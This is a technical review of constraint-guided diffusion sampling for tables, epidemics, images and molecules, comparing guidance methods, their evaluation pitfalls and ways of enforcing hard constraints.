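Comparing steered samples with rejection samples from the same generator cannot reveal the generator's own errors, because both sets share them. Comparing unconstrained samples with real wines held out of training tests the generator separately. Real wines that satisfy the formula would be a more direct reference, but too few exist when the condition is rare.

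### Census rows, wine pairs and epidemics

For the Adult census formula, the median histogram distance was about 0.05 and the largest about 0.13, with negligible error in the correlations. All guided rows satisfied the hard formula. Converting the rows to their final form probably helped, because rounding ages and choosing the largest coordinate for each category can turn near misses into valid rows.

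When the alcohol rule applied to a pair of wines, the average distance was about 0.06 for each wine, and no column exceeded 0.09. The rule held for 99% of guided pairs and all exact pairs. These distances describe each wine separately, so checking the rule's effect on the pair would also require comparing the distribution of the difference in alcohol between guided and exact pairs.

The epidemic generator produced 30 time steps for a population of 100, divided into susceptible, infected and recovered people. In one test, Scassola and colleagues set targets of 95 susceptible and 5 infected people at the start, and 30 susceptible people at step 25. Real-valued outputs almost never match a target exactly, so they reported the average deviation from the three targets, which was below 0.19 of a person.

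The exact samples for this test came from the simulator that produced the training data. Across time steps, the median distance was about 0.11 for the susceptible and 0.13 for the infected, compared with a floor of about 0.04. These distances include errors from both the generator and the guidance.

In the other epidemic test, the rule limited infections to 20 at every step, and 99 of 100 trajectories complied. With so few trajectories, the true rate could be anywhere from about 95% to nearly 100%. The test shows that guidance can enforce the cap, but without a comparison with exact samples, it doesn't show whether the capped epidemics occur with realistic frequencies.

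### The comparison with Universal Guidance

Scassola and colleagues also ran Universal Guidance, which optimises the clean estimate during sampling, on the wine formula and the fixed-point epidemic. Their own method had an average distance of 0.10 on wine and 0.13 on epidemics, compared with 0.29 and 0.47 for Universal Guidance. The gap was wider for the worst wine column (0.15 against 0.85) and the worst epidemic time step (0.25 against 1.0, which means no overlap).

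They then added the parts of Universal Guidance one at a time, with and without a final Langevin correction. The table shows average distances for one wine model and one epidemic model.

| Guidance | Wine | Wine, corrected | Epidemic | Epidemic, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own rule | 0.100 | 0.132 | 0.152 | 0.129 |
| With the forward step | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| With forward and backward steps | 0.238 | 0.141 | 0.197 | 0.126 |
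| With self-recurrence as well | 0.288 | 0.167 | 0.467 | 0.399 |

The backward step and self-recurrence caused most of the harm, with the backward step doing more on wine and self-recurrence more on epidemics. The forward step, which evaluates the penalty on the clean estimate, made little difference on wine and gave the best epidemic results in the table.

The headline comparison makes the difference between the guidance rules look larger than it is, because it sets the paper's method with Langevin correction against Universal Guidance without it. On wine, the models were also trained differently, with k = 50 for the paper's method and k = 30 for Universal Guidance. When both methods use the correction and the same model, the gap shrinks on wine (0.132 against 0.167) but remains large on epidemics (0.129 against 0.399).

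Scassola and colleagues, who ran the comparison, invented one of the two methods and measured distances on only two tasks. Neither task involves images, which Bansal and colleagues designed Universal Guidance to generate. Scassola and colleagues also tried both methods on digit images, without measuring distances, and Universal Guidance did better on the digit-sum task. Together, the results are good evidence that a method can produce convincing images and still distort the distribution of tabular data, but weaker evidence of how large the distortion would be after careful tuning.

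### What marginals and correlations can miss

Samples can have the right marginals (the distributions of single columns) and correlations and still combine the values wrongly. Suppose that half of the permitted wines are in each of two acidity bands. Wines in the lower band have either very little sugar or a great deal, wines in the upper band have a medium amount, and average sugar is the same in both bands. Shuffling the sugar values among the wines would leave both marginals unchanged, and the correlation would stay at zero. But half of the shuffled wines would have a combination of acidity and sugar that never occurs in the exact samples.

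A classifier two-sample test can detect this. The user trains a classifier to tell guided samples from exact ones and measures its accuracy on held-out samples. An accuracy of 50% means it cannot distinguish them. In the shuffled example, the best possible classifier reaches 75%, because it labels the impossible combinations as guided and all other wines as exact.

*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) warns that the test can return 50% accuracy for clearly different distributions if the classifier has too few samples or an unsuitable design. It also describes the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both samples onto many random lines and measures how far the points on each line would have to move to match. This distance is fast to compute, but in high dimensions most random lines miss a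 difference confined to a few directions.

Different measures can rank the same samples differently, so Bischoff and colleagues recommend using several. Each measure needs its own noise floor. For a table with eleven columns, histograms and correlations show where the error is, and a classifier test checks for errors they miss.

When a formula offers alternatives, diversity also needs to be measured separately, using the share of samples that satisfy each one. These shares are easy to compute and interpret, and a missing alternative is immediately visible.

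### When rejection sampling is too slow

A few exact samples are still useful. At an acceptance rate of 1.67%, collecting 100 of them takes about 6,000 draws. With 100 samples, the standard error for a share of 80% is 4 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal that a sampler has neglected one of two alternatives.

Users can also store the unconstrained draws and reuse the same pool of 300,000 wines for any number of formulas and values of k, because each new check only requires evaluating another penalty. Instead of accepting or rejecting wines, the user can give each one the importance weight e^c and compute weighted histograms. For a steep penalty, weighting adds little precision over rejection, since nearly all weights are close to 0 or 1. Importance weights help more when the user has exact samples from a looser formula and wants to estimate the results of a slightly stricter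 one.

If too few samples satisfy the full formula even in a large pool, a looser version can test the sampler. Lowering the alcohol threshold or dropping a clause raises the acceptance rate and can leave the OR intact. A sampler that fails the looser test is unlikely to handle the full formula. Passing is weaker evidence that it will, because approximate guidance becomes less accurate as the constraint gets stricter.

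In low-dimensional test cases, the user can calculate the correct answer. Scassola and colleagues trained a generator on an equal mixture of two normal distributions, one with mean −3 and standard deviation 0.5, the other with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. Under the rule x ≥ 0, they could not distinguish guided samples from exact ones. But this rule leaves only one of the two peaks, so it doesn't test whether the sampler divides its samples correctly between peaks. The rule "x ≤ −3 or x ≥ 5" would test this, because 76% of the samples should fall in the lower region and 24% in the upper.

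When the data come from a simulator, it can provide the reference samples, as in the epidemic test. The simulator may be much faster than the generator, and the user can often build part of the condition into the starting state. For example, if every epidemic starts with 95 susceptible and 5 infected people, rejection sampling only has to check the number at step 25.

### Steering and grading with the same classifier

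For image conditions such as "this is a goldfinch", a classifier has to replace the hard formula. If the same classifier also steered the sampler, the satisfaction score is inflated, because guidance steers toward images the classifier accepts, including those it accepts by mistake, and grading then counts those mistakes as successes.

Shen and colleagues showed such mistakes by following the gradients of two classifiers for 1,000 steps from a random background, without a diffusion model. The gradients of a classifier trained on noisy images produced something that looked like the target bird, while those of an ordinary classifier produced no recognisable bird. A high score from an ordinary classifier after steering is therefore weak evidence that the image shows the right object.

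Grading with a separate classifier reduces the problem but may not remove it, because two networks can share weaknesses. Running the grading classifier on real images that meet the condition shows what score a perfect generator would get. People should also look at a random selection of the generated images.

*Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* surveyed 17 guidance papers and found a high risk of circular evaluation in at least four. One method, FreeDoM, used the same networks for guidance and evaluation. Fifteen of the papers reported neither precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) nor recall (the share of real images that the generated ones cover). A sampler that keeps producing the same realistic image has high precision but low recall.

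Most of the papers that gave a sample size for the FID or a similar measure used far fewer than the recommended 50,000 images. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (2025), which follows the benchmark of Ye and colleagues, attributes its initially high FIDs mainly to small samples. The scores improved when the evaluation used 50,000 images.

### Later tests of training-free guidance

The July 2026 paper that contains the survey also introduced a test that uses one classifier to steer and another to grade. The generators produced images from 30 general bird classes, and guidance had to turn each result into one of 143 species. Each test used 64 images per species at each of several guidance strengths.

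Successful guidance narrows the output to a few species, which moves it away from the full range of ImageNet photographs and makes the usual FID worse. The test therefore also computed FID against bird photographs. At the same accuracy of about 26.6%, a generator that predicts clean images had a bird FID of 32.9 and one that predicts noise had 38.1 (lower is better). Their usual FIDs were almost the same, at 6.9 and 6.7.

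Stronger guidance raised the noise-predicting model's accuracy to 29.6%, but many of its images repeated the same poses and dark backgrounds. The models also differed in design and size, so what they predict may not explain the whole gap. Because the reference pooled all the bird species, a realistic picture of the wrong species could still score well.

In *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025) tested distributions more directly. They built signals of 64 numbers from random jumps with known distributions, then blurred the signals, removed values or added noise. A classical sampling method can draw from the correct conditional distribution for these signals. They tested three algorithms from other groups, including diffusion posterior sampling, which evaluates the penalty on the clean estimate.

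Their main check of the distribution was coverage. For each of 1,000 test signals, an algorithm generated 50 possible originals, and the test was whether the true signal lay in the region containing the most probable 90% of them. A correct sampler's region should contain the true signal 90% of the time. The classical method came very close to 90%. For most kinds of signal, diffusion posterior sampling and one other algorithm had coverage of almost zero, so their samples were bunched too tightly. DPnP, the third diffusion algorithm, came closest of the three but usually fell short.

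Coverage is a severe test in high dimensions. If a sampler's samples from a normal distribution had the correct mean but only half the correct variance, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, its coverage would be about 76% in one dimension and less than 1% in 64.

The sample averages were often very accurate despite the poor coverage. For blurred signals with normally distributed jumps, the average from diffusion posterior sampling had a squared error only about 3% above the lowest possible, so a user who checked only averages would have missed the problem. However, Zach and colleagues tuned the algorithms for accurate averages, and tuning for coverage might have improved the spread.

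They also replaced the trained denoiser with a nearly exact one. Except for signals with extreme jumps, this generally changed the accuracy of the averages less than switching algorithms did, so better training alone would not close most of the gaps. They conditioned on noisy measurements, which correspond to squared-error penalties. There is still no independent benchmark of this kind for logical formulas with separate alternatives.

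## Diagnosing failures and deciding when to use a hard constraint

There is no standard benchmark for logical steering, so users have to diagnose failures from their symptoms. A low satisfaction rate is easy to notice, but a sampler with a rate near 100% may still ignore some permitted alternatives, produce implausible samples, or satisfy the formula in a way nobody intended.

### Missing alternatives

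In Scassola and colleagues' digit-sum experiment, the formula joined nine alternatives with OR, from "1 and 9" to "9 and 1", but the steered pairs all combined 2 with 8 or 4 with 6.

Counting how often each combination appears reveals this failure quickly. If all digits are equally common, those combinations should make up four ninths of the output, so a correct sampler would produce ten such pairs in a row only about 3 times in 10,000. Rejection sampling can also provide reference samples, since about one random pair in eleven adds up to ten.

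Scassola and colleagues did not establish the cause, but the gradient of the OR probably contributed. Suppose that, partway through a run, the classifier gives "4" a probability of 0.3 and "3" a probability of 0.2 for the first image, and gives "6" 0.3 and "7" 0.2 for the second. Each atom requires a probability of 1. The total margins of the two alternatives differ by only 0.2, but at k = 30 their penalties are about −42 and −48, so "4 and 6" gets about 400 times as much of the gradient as "3 and 7", which is enough to settle the outcome.

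That explains why each pair is settled early, but not why the same combinations always resulted. The sampler applied the classifier to noisy images, which are unlike its training data, and the classifier may have favoured the same few digits every time. The fix that worked is consistent with this explanation. Forward universal guidance evaluates the same formula on the clean estimate, and it restored all the pairs, though it needs an extra backward pass per step.

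Changing the atom would add no overhead and is worth trying first. Using the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the penalty reduces the ratio of the weights in the example from 400 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. The logarithm also keeps a useful slope for unlikely digits. At a probability of 0.001, its slope with respect to the classifier's raw score for that digit is about 1, compared with about 0.03 for the original atom.

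Removing the OR is a more reliable remedy. If the alternatives exclude each other, the user can estimate each one's share of unconstrained samples, pick one at random in proportion to those shares, and steer toward it alone. For digit pairs, the share of "3 and 7" is the share of 3s times the share of 7s. The user needs enough unconstrained samples to estimate the share of the rarest alternative.

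Samples can also lose variety when the constraint contains no OR. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, steered small photographs toward simple pixel rules, such as a minimum share of red pixels. When they rescaled every guidance step to the same length, all 64 images in a batch satisfied the red rule, but most showed a small object on a red field. Without rescaling, every image still satisfied the rule, and the images kept the content of the unguided pictures.

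### Valid but unrealistic samples

Scassola and colleagues also required digit images to match their mirror image pixel by pixel. About 30% of the results were not recognisable digits, compared with about 10% of unconstrained images. The researchers suggest the generator itself is probably the cause.

This is possible even though the rate tripled. Most digits are asymmetric, so a symmetry rule discards many valid images. If invalid shapes are about four times as likely as valid ones to be symmetric, exact conditioning would raise their share from 10% to 30%. To test this, a user can rank a large set of unconstrained images by symmetry and inspect the most symmetric ones. If about 30% of them are invalid, better guidance won't help, and the user needs a better generator or another atom that checks whether the image shows a digit. If few are invalid, the guidance is distorting the images, and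 a smaller k or more sampling steps should help.

Forward guidance reduced the invalid share to about 15.6%, but most of the images were of the digit 1. A preference for 1s may be correct, because a vertical stroke is easy to make symmetric. Only a comparison with exact samples could show how strong the preference should be.

Symmetric portraits had a similar bias toward plain backgrounds and faces seen from the front. The symmetry rule itself favours both. For example, a face in profile can't be symmetric.

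The rule in the colour experiment was that a portrait's average red, green and blue values should match those of a chosen dark or light colour. The samples reached the target and stayed realistic, but often by changing the background or hair, adding heavy shadows or tinting the whole picture, because an average doesn't specify where the colour should go. Scassola and colleagues suggest matching a whole distribution of colours instead. Another option is to apply the rule to one region of the picture, but this requires a way to locate that region.

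### Formulas that hold only on paper

A sampler can satisfy a classifier atom without producing what the atom is meant to detect. Shen and colleagues found that the classifier's loss can fall even when the requested bird is missing from the image. The gradient can also be inaccurate because the clean estimate differs from the final image. *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (2023) describes this mismatch as usual for methods that rely on this estimate.

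Two checks distinguish these causes. If the clean estimates satisfy the rule throughout the run but the finished sample does not, the estimates are misleading. If the finished sample satisfies the guiding classifier but a second classifier or a person rejects it, the sampler has exploited errors in the guiding classifier.

To counter exploitation, Shen and colleagues average the gradient over randomly altered copies of the clean estimate, which takes about ten classifier evaluations per step. Combined with an adaptive step size, this raised the images' text-matching score from 25.9 to 27.7. They guided generation with one version of CLIP and scored the images with a larger one. None of the methods they tested could reliably place one object to the left of or below another. They attribute this limit to CLIP, and stronger guidance can't enforce a distinction that the atom doesn't measure.

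Logical formulas can also hold for an unintended reason. Logicians call an implication vacuously true when its premise is false. Consider "residual sugar ≤ 5 → citric acid ≥ 0.5", and suppose that 60% of unconstrained wines have at most 5 units of sugar and that 5% of those have enough citric acid. The rule permits the 40% of wines with more sugar, but only 3% of wines satisfy both conditions. In the exact conditional distribution, 93% of wines have more than 5 units of sugar and so satisfy the rule vacuously. An analyst who wanted low-sugar wines with plenty of citric acid would get very few, even though the sampler hasn't made a mistake.

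The satisfaction rate doesn't show whether a sampler is satisfying an if-then rule by making its premise false. If 93% of a sampler's wines have too much sugar for the rule to apply and all the others break it, the sampler still scores 93%. A better test reports how often the premise is true and how often the conclusion holds in those cases.

If the user wants the premise to always hold, it belongs in the formula as a separate clause. If they want to preserve the original 60/40 split, they can generate 60% of the wines under "sugar ≤ 5 AND citric acid ≥ 0.5" and 40% under "sugar > 5". The first group takes more compute because only 3% of unconstrained wines meet its condition.

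Rules with "for all" have the same weakness, because they are true when the list they apply to is empty. A car that never enters the stop region satisfies "whenever the car is in the stop region, it eventually stands still there". "Every position that shows a dog shows something black" is true of a picture without a dog, so it also needs the rule "there is a dog". For temporal rules, the final check should use exact robustness, because a smoothed measure can be positive for a trajectory that violates the rule.

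### No effect

If guidance seems to do nothing, the first step is to record the size of its gradient at each noise level. A small gradient at high noise is normal. Jaiswal and Farooque prove that the correct probability of satisfying a rule varies less between samples as noise increases. For the rule "the digit is 3", the variance they measured fell by a factor of 492 between steps 100 and 900 of the noising process, and the average guidance gradient fell from 2.32 to 0.225. Raising k to compensate would push samples in directions that carry little information.

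If the gradient is near zero at low noise while the formula is still false, this indicates that the penalty is flat. Possible causes include a Łukasiewicz AND, a classifier atom with a probability near zero, and numerical overflow. Logarithmic penalties computed in a numerically stable form fix all three.

If the gradient is large but the samples still don't satisfy the rule, the generator may too rarely produce samples that satisfy it. Shen and colleagues describe a face generator that mostly produced faces turned to the right. An existing method failed to turn them left in 50 steps, but their adaptive step size, called a Polyak step size, succeeded. It divides the gradient by its squared length and multiplies the result by the size of the predicted noise, so a small gradient produces a long step.

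Other ways of rescaling guidance can do harm. At a given noise level, exact guidance tends to push harder on samples that are less likely to satisfy the rule. Making all guidance steps equally long removes this difference. In Jaiswal and Farooque's experiments, doing so while holding the average step length constant lowered the share of samples that satisfied the rule by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points. Their guidance came from a trained network, so the result may not carry over to formulas evaluated on estimates of the clean sample.

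Counting the unconstrained samples that satisfy a rule shows how rarely the generator meets it without guidance. If none of 10,000 samples does, the true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Loosening the rule in steps shows whether the generator comes close. For example, if a rule requires wines with 14% alcohol and the generator reaches 13%, gradual tightening may work. If it stops at 11%, guidance has to create wines that the model never learned to generate, and more training data is the better remedy.

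### Contradictory clauses and unstable sampling

Samples may also never satisfy a formula because its clauses contradict each other. For simple inequalities, a program can check this before sampling by listing every way to satisfy the formula. The wine formula has two acidity bands and two ways to satisfy the implication, which gives four combinations of ranges. If every combination contained an impossible range, such as "at least 11 and at most 10", the formula would be contradictory.

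When some atoms are classifiers, listing the combinations doesn't work, but doubling k helps show whether the formula can be satisfied. If it can, and sampling works well, the average penalty moves toward zero. If two clauses contradict each other by a fixed margin, the average penalty roughly doubles. Clauses can also be logically compatible but rarely hold together in the data. For example, each of two clauses might hold for 20% of unconstrained wines while both hold for only 0.01%, far below the 4% expected if they were independent.

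Instability near the end of a run often comes from a poor score estimate at low noise. To test for this, the user can run the Langevin steps without any constraint, starting from ordinary generated samples, and check that the distribution stays the same. If the columns drift, the cause is the score estimate or the step size, not the penalty. Smaller steps should stop the drift if the step size is the cause.

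A poor score usually requires retraining, with the measures described earlier for low noise. However, models trained with one of these measures, Scassola and colleagues' alternative objective, failed completely under forward guidance on tables and time series. Running the Langevin steps at a small positive noise level takes less compute than retraining. The guided score remains nearly correct at that level if the noise is much narrower than the zone in which the penalty changes.

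In combinations of conditional models, NOT can also cause instability because it amplifies small errors in the estimated probabilities.

### The limit of a finite penalty

Even a perfect sampler for the soft target can return a sample that breaks the rule, because a finite penalty never reduces a sample's probability to zero, however large k is. At a violation rate of 1%, a batch of 100 samples has a 63% chance of containing at least one violation. This rate may be acceptable for synthetic wine data, but not for a robot that must stay away from a person.

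The simplest way to guarantee the constraint is to check every finished sample against the hard formula and discard those that fail. In the wine experiment, about 86% of guided samples passed, so filtering would require generating only about 16% more samples.

Filtering leaves a slight distortion because the soft penalty also reduces the weight of permitted samples near a threshold. Weighting each surviving sample by e^(−c) corrects this distortion, but not errors in the guidance itself. Filtering also can't help if no guided sample passes.

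### Projection at each step

Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, present a method called Neuro-Symbolic Diffusion. After every denoising step, it moves the sample to the nearest point that satisfies the rule:

P(x) = the permitted y that minimises ‖x − y‖²

For the constraint "alcohol ≥ 11", the projection changes 10.2 to 11 and leaves 11.5 unchanged. The model represents text and molecules as token probabilities, so for these the projection searches for the smallest change in the probabilities that makes the most likely sequence satisfy the constraint.

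When the nearest point has no simple formula, the method searches for it. With v for the size of the violation, it minimises

‖x − y‖² + λv + (μ/2)v²

by gradient descent on y. It then adds μv to λ, increases μ up to a limit, and repeats until the violation is small enough. Unlike a fixed penalty, this one keeps getting stronger as long as the violation remains.

Christopher and colleagues guarantee success only for convex rules, where every point on a straight line between two permitted samples is also permitted. The wine formula is not convex, because the line between the two acidity bands passes through forbidden values. A program can project onto each of the four combinations of ranges and choose the nearest result. But this always sends an acidity of 6.9 to 6 rather than 8, so it can produce wrong proportions, as an OR does. Projection also constrains noisy samples, even though a noisy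 reading of 10 could finish above 11 without projection.

The experiments show both the benefits and the costs:

| Task | Failures without projection | With projection | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid five reactive structures in molecules | 8–17% for each structure | 0% | Novel molecules that passed all five rose from 132 to 392 |
| Generate molecules that are easy to synthesise | 89.4% | 0% | Valid molecules fell from 895 to 353, and novel ones from 345 to 36 |
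| Avoid toxic text | 32.1% | 0% | Average perplexity rose from 46.7 to 61.6 |
| Guide nine robots without collisions | 55% | 7% | None reported here |

The synthesis and toxicity rows use the strictest thresholds tested. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so the increase suggests less fluent writing. A trained classifier defined toxicity, so 0% means that it accepted every text, though some readers might still find some of them toxic. The guarantee excludes the robot rules because they are not convex, and the remaining 7% of failures illustrate why. The 55% is the failure rate of an earlier diffusion-based planner.

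In another experiment, the method set the exact share of damaged pixels in images of a material. Christopher and colleagues call this problem convex, but averaging two images that each have 50% damaged pixels can produce an image with a different share. The projection still works because sorting the pixels by value identifies which ones to change. In practice, having an exact way to find the nearest permitted sample matters more than convexity.

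Projecting only the finished sample takes less compute but distorts the output more. If alcohol has mean 10.5 and standard deviation 1, about 69% of wines fall below 11, and a final projection would set all of them to exactly 11. In a test with videos of moving objects, Christopher and colleagues found that correcting only at the end put the objects in the right place but visibly damaged the images.

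### Constraint layers for tables

A constraint layer is a function at the end of a generator that converts any raw output into a row that satisfies the constraints. For linear inequalities, it can process the columns one at a time and clip each value to the range that the earlier columns allow. The wine table, for example, has columns for free and total sulfur dioxide, and the free amount can't exceed the total. If the network outputs 110 for free and 100 for total, the layer keeps the total and lowers the free amount to 100.

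The layer guarantees the rule for every row and takes almost no time, but the order of the columns affects the result. If the layer processed the free amount first, it would raise the total to 110 instead. An OR requires a choice between ranges, as with the two acidity bands.

Constraint layers are best suited to permanent rules, such as a total that can't be smaller than its parts. If the layer is present during training, the generator can learn to produce good rows with it. Adding the layer to a finished generator only corrects its output, and like other such corrections, this tends to place many values exactly on a boundary. Enforcing a condition that few rows meet, such as "alcohol ≥ 11", would then change most rows.

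### Conditioning with Doob's h-transform

For a hard constraint, the exact guidance term is ∇ log h, where h(x, t) is the probability that a noisy sample x at noise level t will finish inside the permitted set. This way of conditioning a process is Doob's h-transform. *SDDBMs* (2026) describes soft constraints in the same framework.

Hard and soft constraints differ most near the end of a run. Suppose a sample is 0.1 below a threshold and the generator's density is roughly flat there. The exact push from a hard constraint is about 15 when the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and about 1,010 at 0.01, and it keeps growing as the noise disappears. By contrast, the push from a single soft inequality at k = 30 never exceeds 30.

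The probability h has to be learned. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, run the pre-trained generator many times and label each run 1 if it ends in the permitted set and 0 otherwise. They then train a network to predict the label from the run's intermediate samples. The prediction that minimizes the expected squared error is h.

An accurate estimate of h can still have an inaccurate gradient, so the second algorithm trains a separate network for ∇h. Over a short step of size δ, random noise moves the sample by √δ · z and changes h by about √δ · z · ∇h. Multiplying the two changes, dividing by δ and averaging gives ∇h. For a two-dimensional normal distribution constrained to have both coordinates above 1, training this separate network reduced the Wasserstein distance to the correct distribution from 0.345 to 0.077.

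The financial test was harder. Guo and colleagues generated 64-day returns for four shares, given that Tesla lost more than 5% over the last ten days. In unconstrained samples that met this condition, an equally weighted portfolio returned −2.2% on average over the evaluation period. At the theoretically correct guidance strength of 1, the two algorithms gave about −0.01% and −0.36%. Raising the strengths to 5 and 2 respectively changed these averages to −1.3% and −1.1%, still well short of −2.2%. In a test on later market data, however, the 5% and 10% quantiles of the generated portfolio returns were within one percentage point of the real ones.

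In practice, a learned h-transform doesn't guarantee that every sample satisfies the rule. In a test by Guo and colleagues with exponentially distributed waiting times that had to exceed 1, about 9% of samples were below 1. They tuned the guidance strength and present the result as a realistic softening of the rule. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) describes practical guidance in general as a controlled departure from the h-transform.

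Guo and colleagues also prove a bound that applies to rejection sampling. Conditioning can multiply the generator's error, measured by total variation distance, by up to 1.5/ρ, where ρ is the probability of the permitted set under the real data. For ρ = 1.67%, the factor is about 90, so a generator that is off by 0.5% overall could be off by up to 45% on the permitted wines. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows why a small overall error can matter when the condition is rare.

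### Learning from pass-or-fail labels

Jaiswal and Farooque learn h with less computation by using the noisy-classifier approach described at the start. A program labels clean training data as passing or failing, so the rule doesn't need a differentiable formula. This labelling doesn't require running the diffusion model, whereas a competing method evaluated the model 5 million times to obtain 5,000 labelled outcomes.

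For a rule that 1.7% of unguided samples satisfied, guidance reduced the sampling needed per valid image by a factor of 53 to 55. The largest possible factor is about 59, since rejection sampling needs about 59 draws on average to get one valid image. For rules that 30.8% and 22.5% of unguided samples satisfied, the factors were only 3.0 and 4.2. These figures don't include training.

The method raised the share of molecules that passed a drug-likeness filter from 54.3% to 96.8%. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the share of images that satisfied the constraint from 7.2% to 60.0%, so two in five still failed. If every sample must comply, the method also needs a final filter.

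### The case for soft constraints

Besides approximating hard constraints, soft constraints have two advantages. They need no training for a new formula, unlike a learned h-transform. The gradient of a soft penalty also gives a direction for improving samples that fail badly, which a pass-or-fail label can't do by itself.

Some rules have no well-defined hard version. A real-valued generator has zero probability of producing exactly 30 susceptible people at step 25 of an epidemic, so rejection sampling would never accept a sample. A soft equality gives a usable target, and rounding can make the final number exact. Noisy measurements also need a tolerance. If a blurred photograph contains camera noise, a restoration that matches every pixel exactly will also reproduce the noise.

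Soft constraints can also be misleading. Guo and colleagues simulated a hospital during flu season by conditioning on frequent arrivals and long treatments. Queues grew without limit under both the hard and soft conditions, but more slowly under the soft one. They consider the soft version more realistic because it covers a wider range of cases, but they did not compare it with records from a real flu season. A planner who relied on it could underestimate how many beds are needed.

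### Choosing a method

| Situation | Suitable method | Does every returned sample comply? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference, a noisy measurement or a formula that changes often | Soft penalty | No | Tuning, and some error in the distribution |
| A checkable rule that most guided samples satisfy | Soft penalty, then a filter | Yes | One run divided by the pass rate |
| Correct frequencies, with a fast generator or a common condition | Rejection sampling with the hard formula | Yes | Many discarded samples when the condition is rare |
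| A rule with an exact nearest permitted sample | Projection at each step | Yes | Extra computation, and distorted frequencies |
| Permanent linear rules in a table, with a generator still to train | Constraint layer | Yes | Values on boundaries, and dependence on column order |
| A pass-or-fail program and many samples under one rule | Learned h-transform, then a filter | Yes, after filtering | Labels and training for each rule |
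| Keywords or a fixed format in text | Automaton during generation | Yes | Many states for complex rules |
| A property that only a trained classifier can judge | Soft penalty, with a second classifier and human checks | No | Inspection, and a risk that the classifiers share errors |
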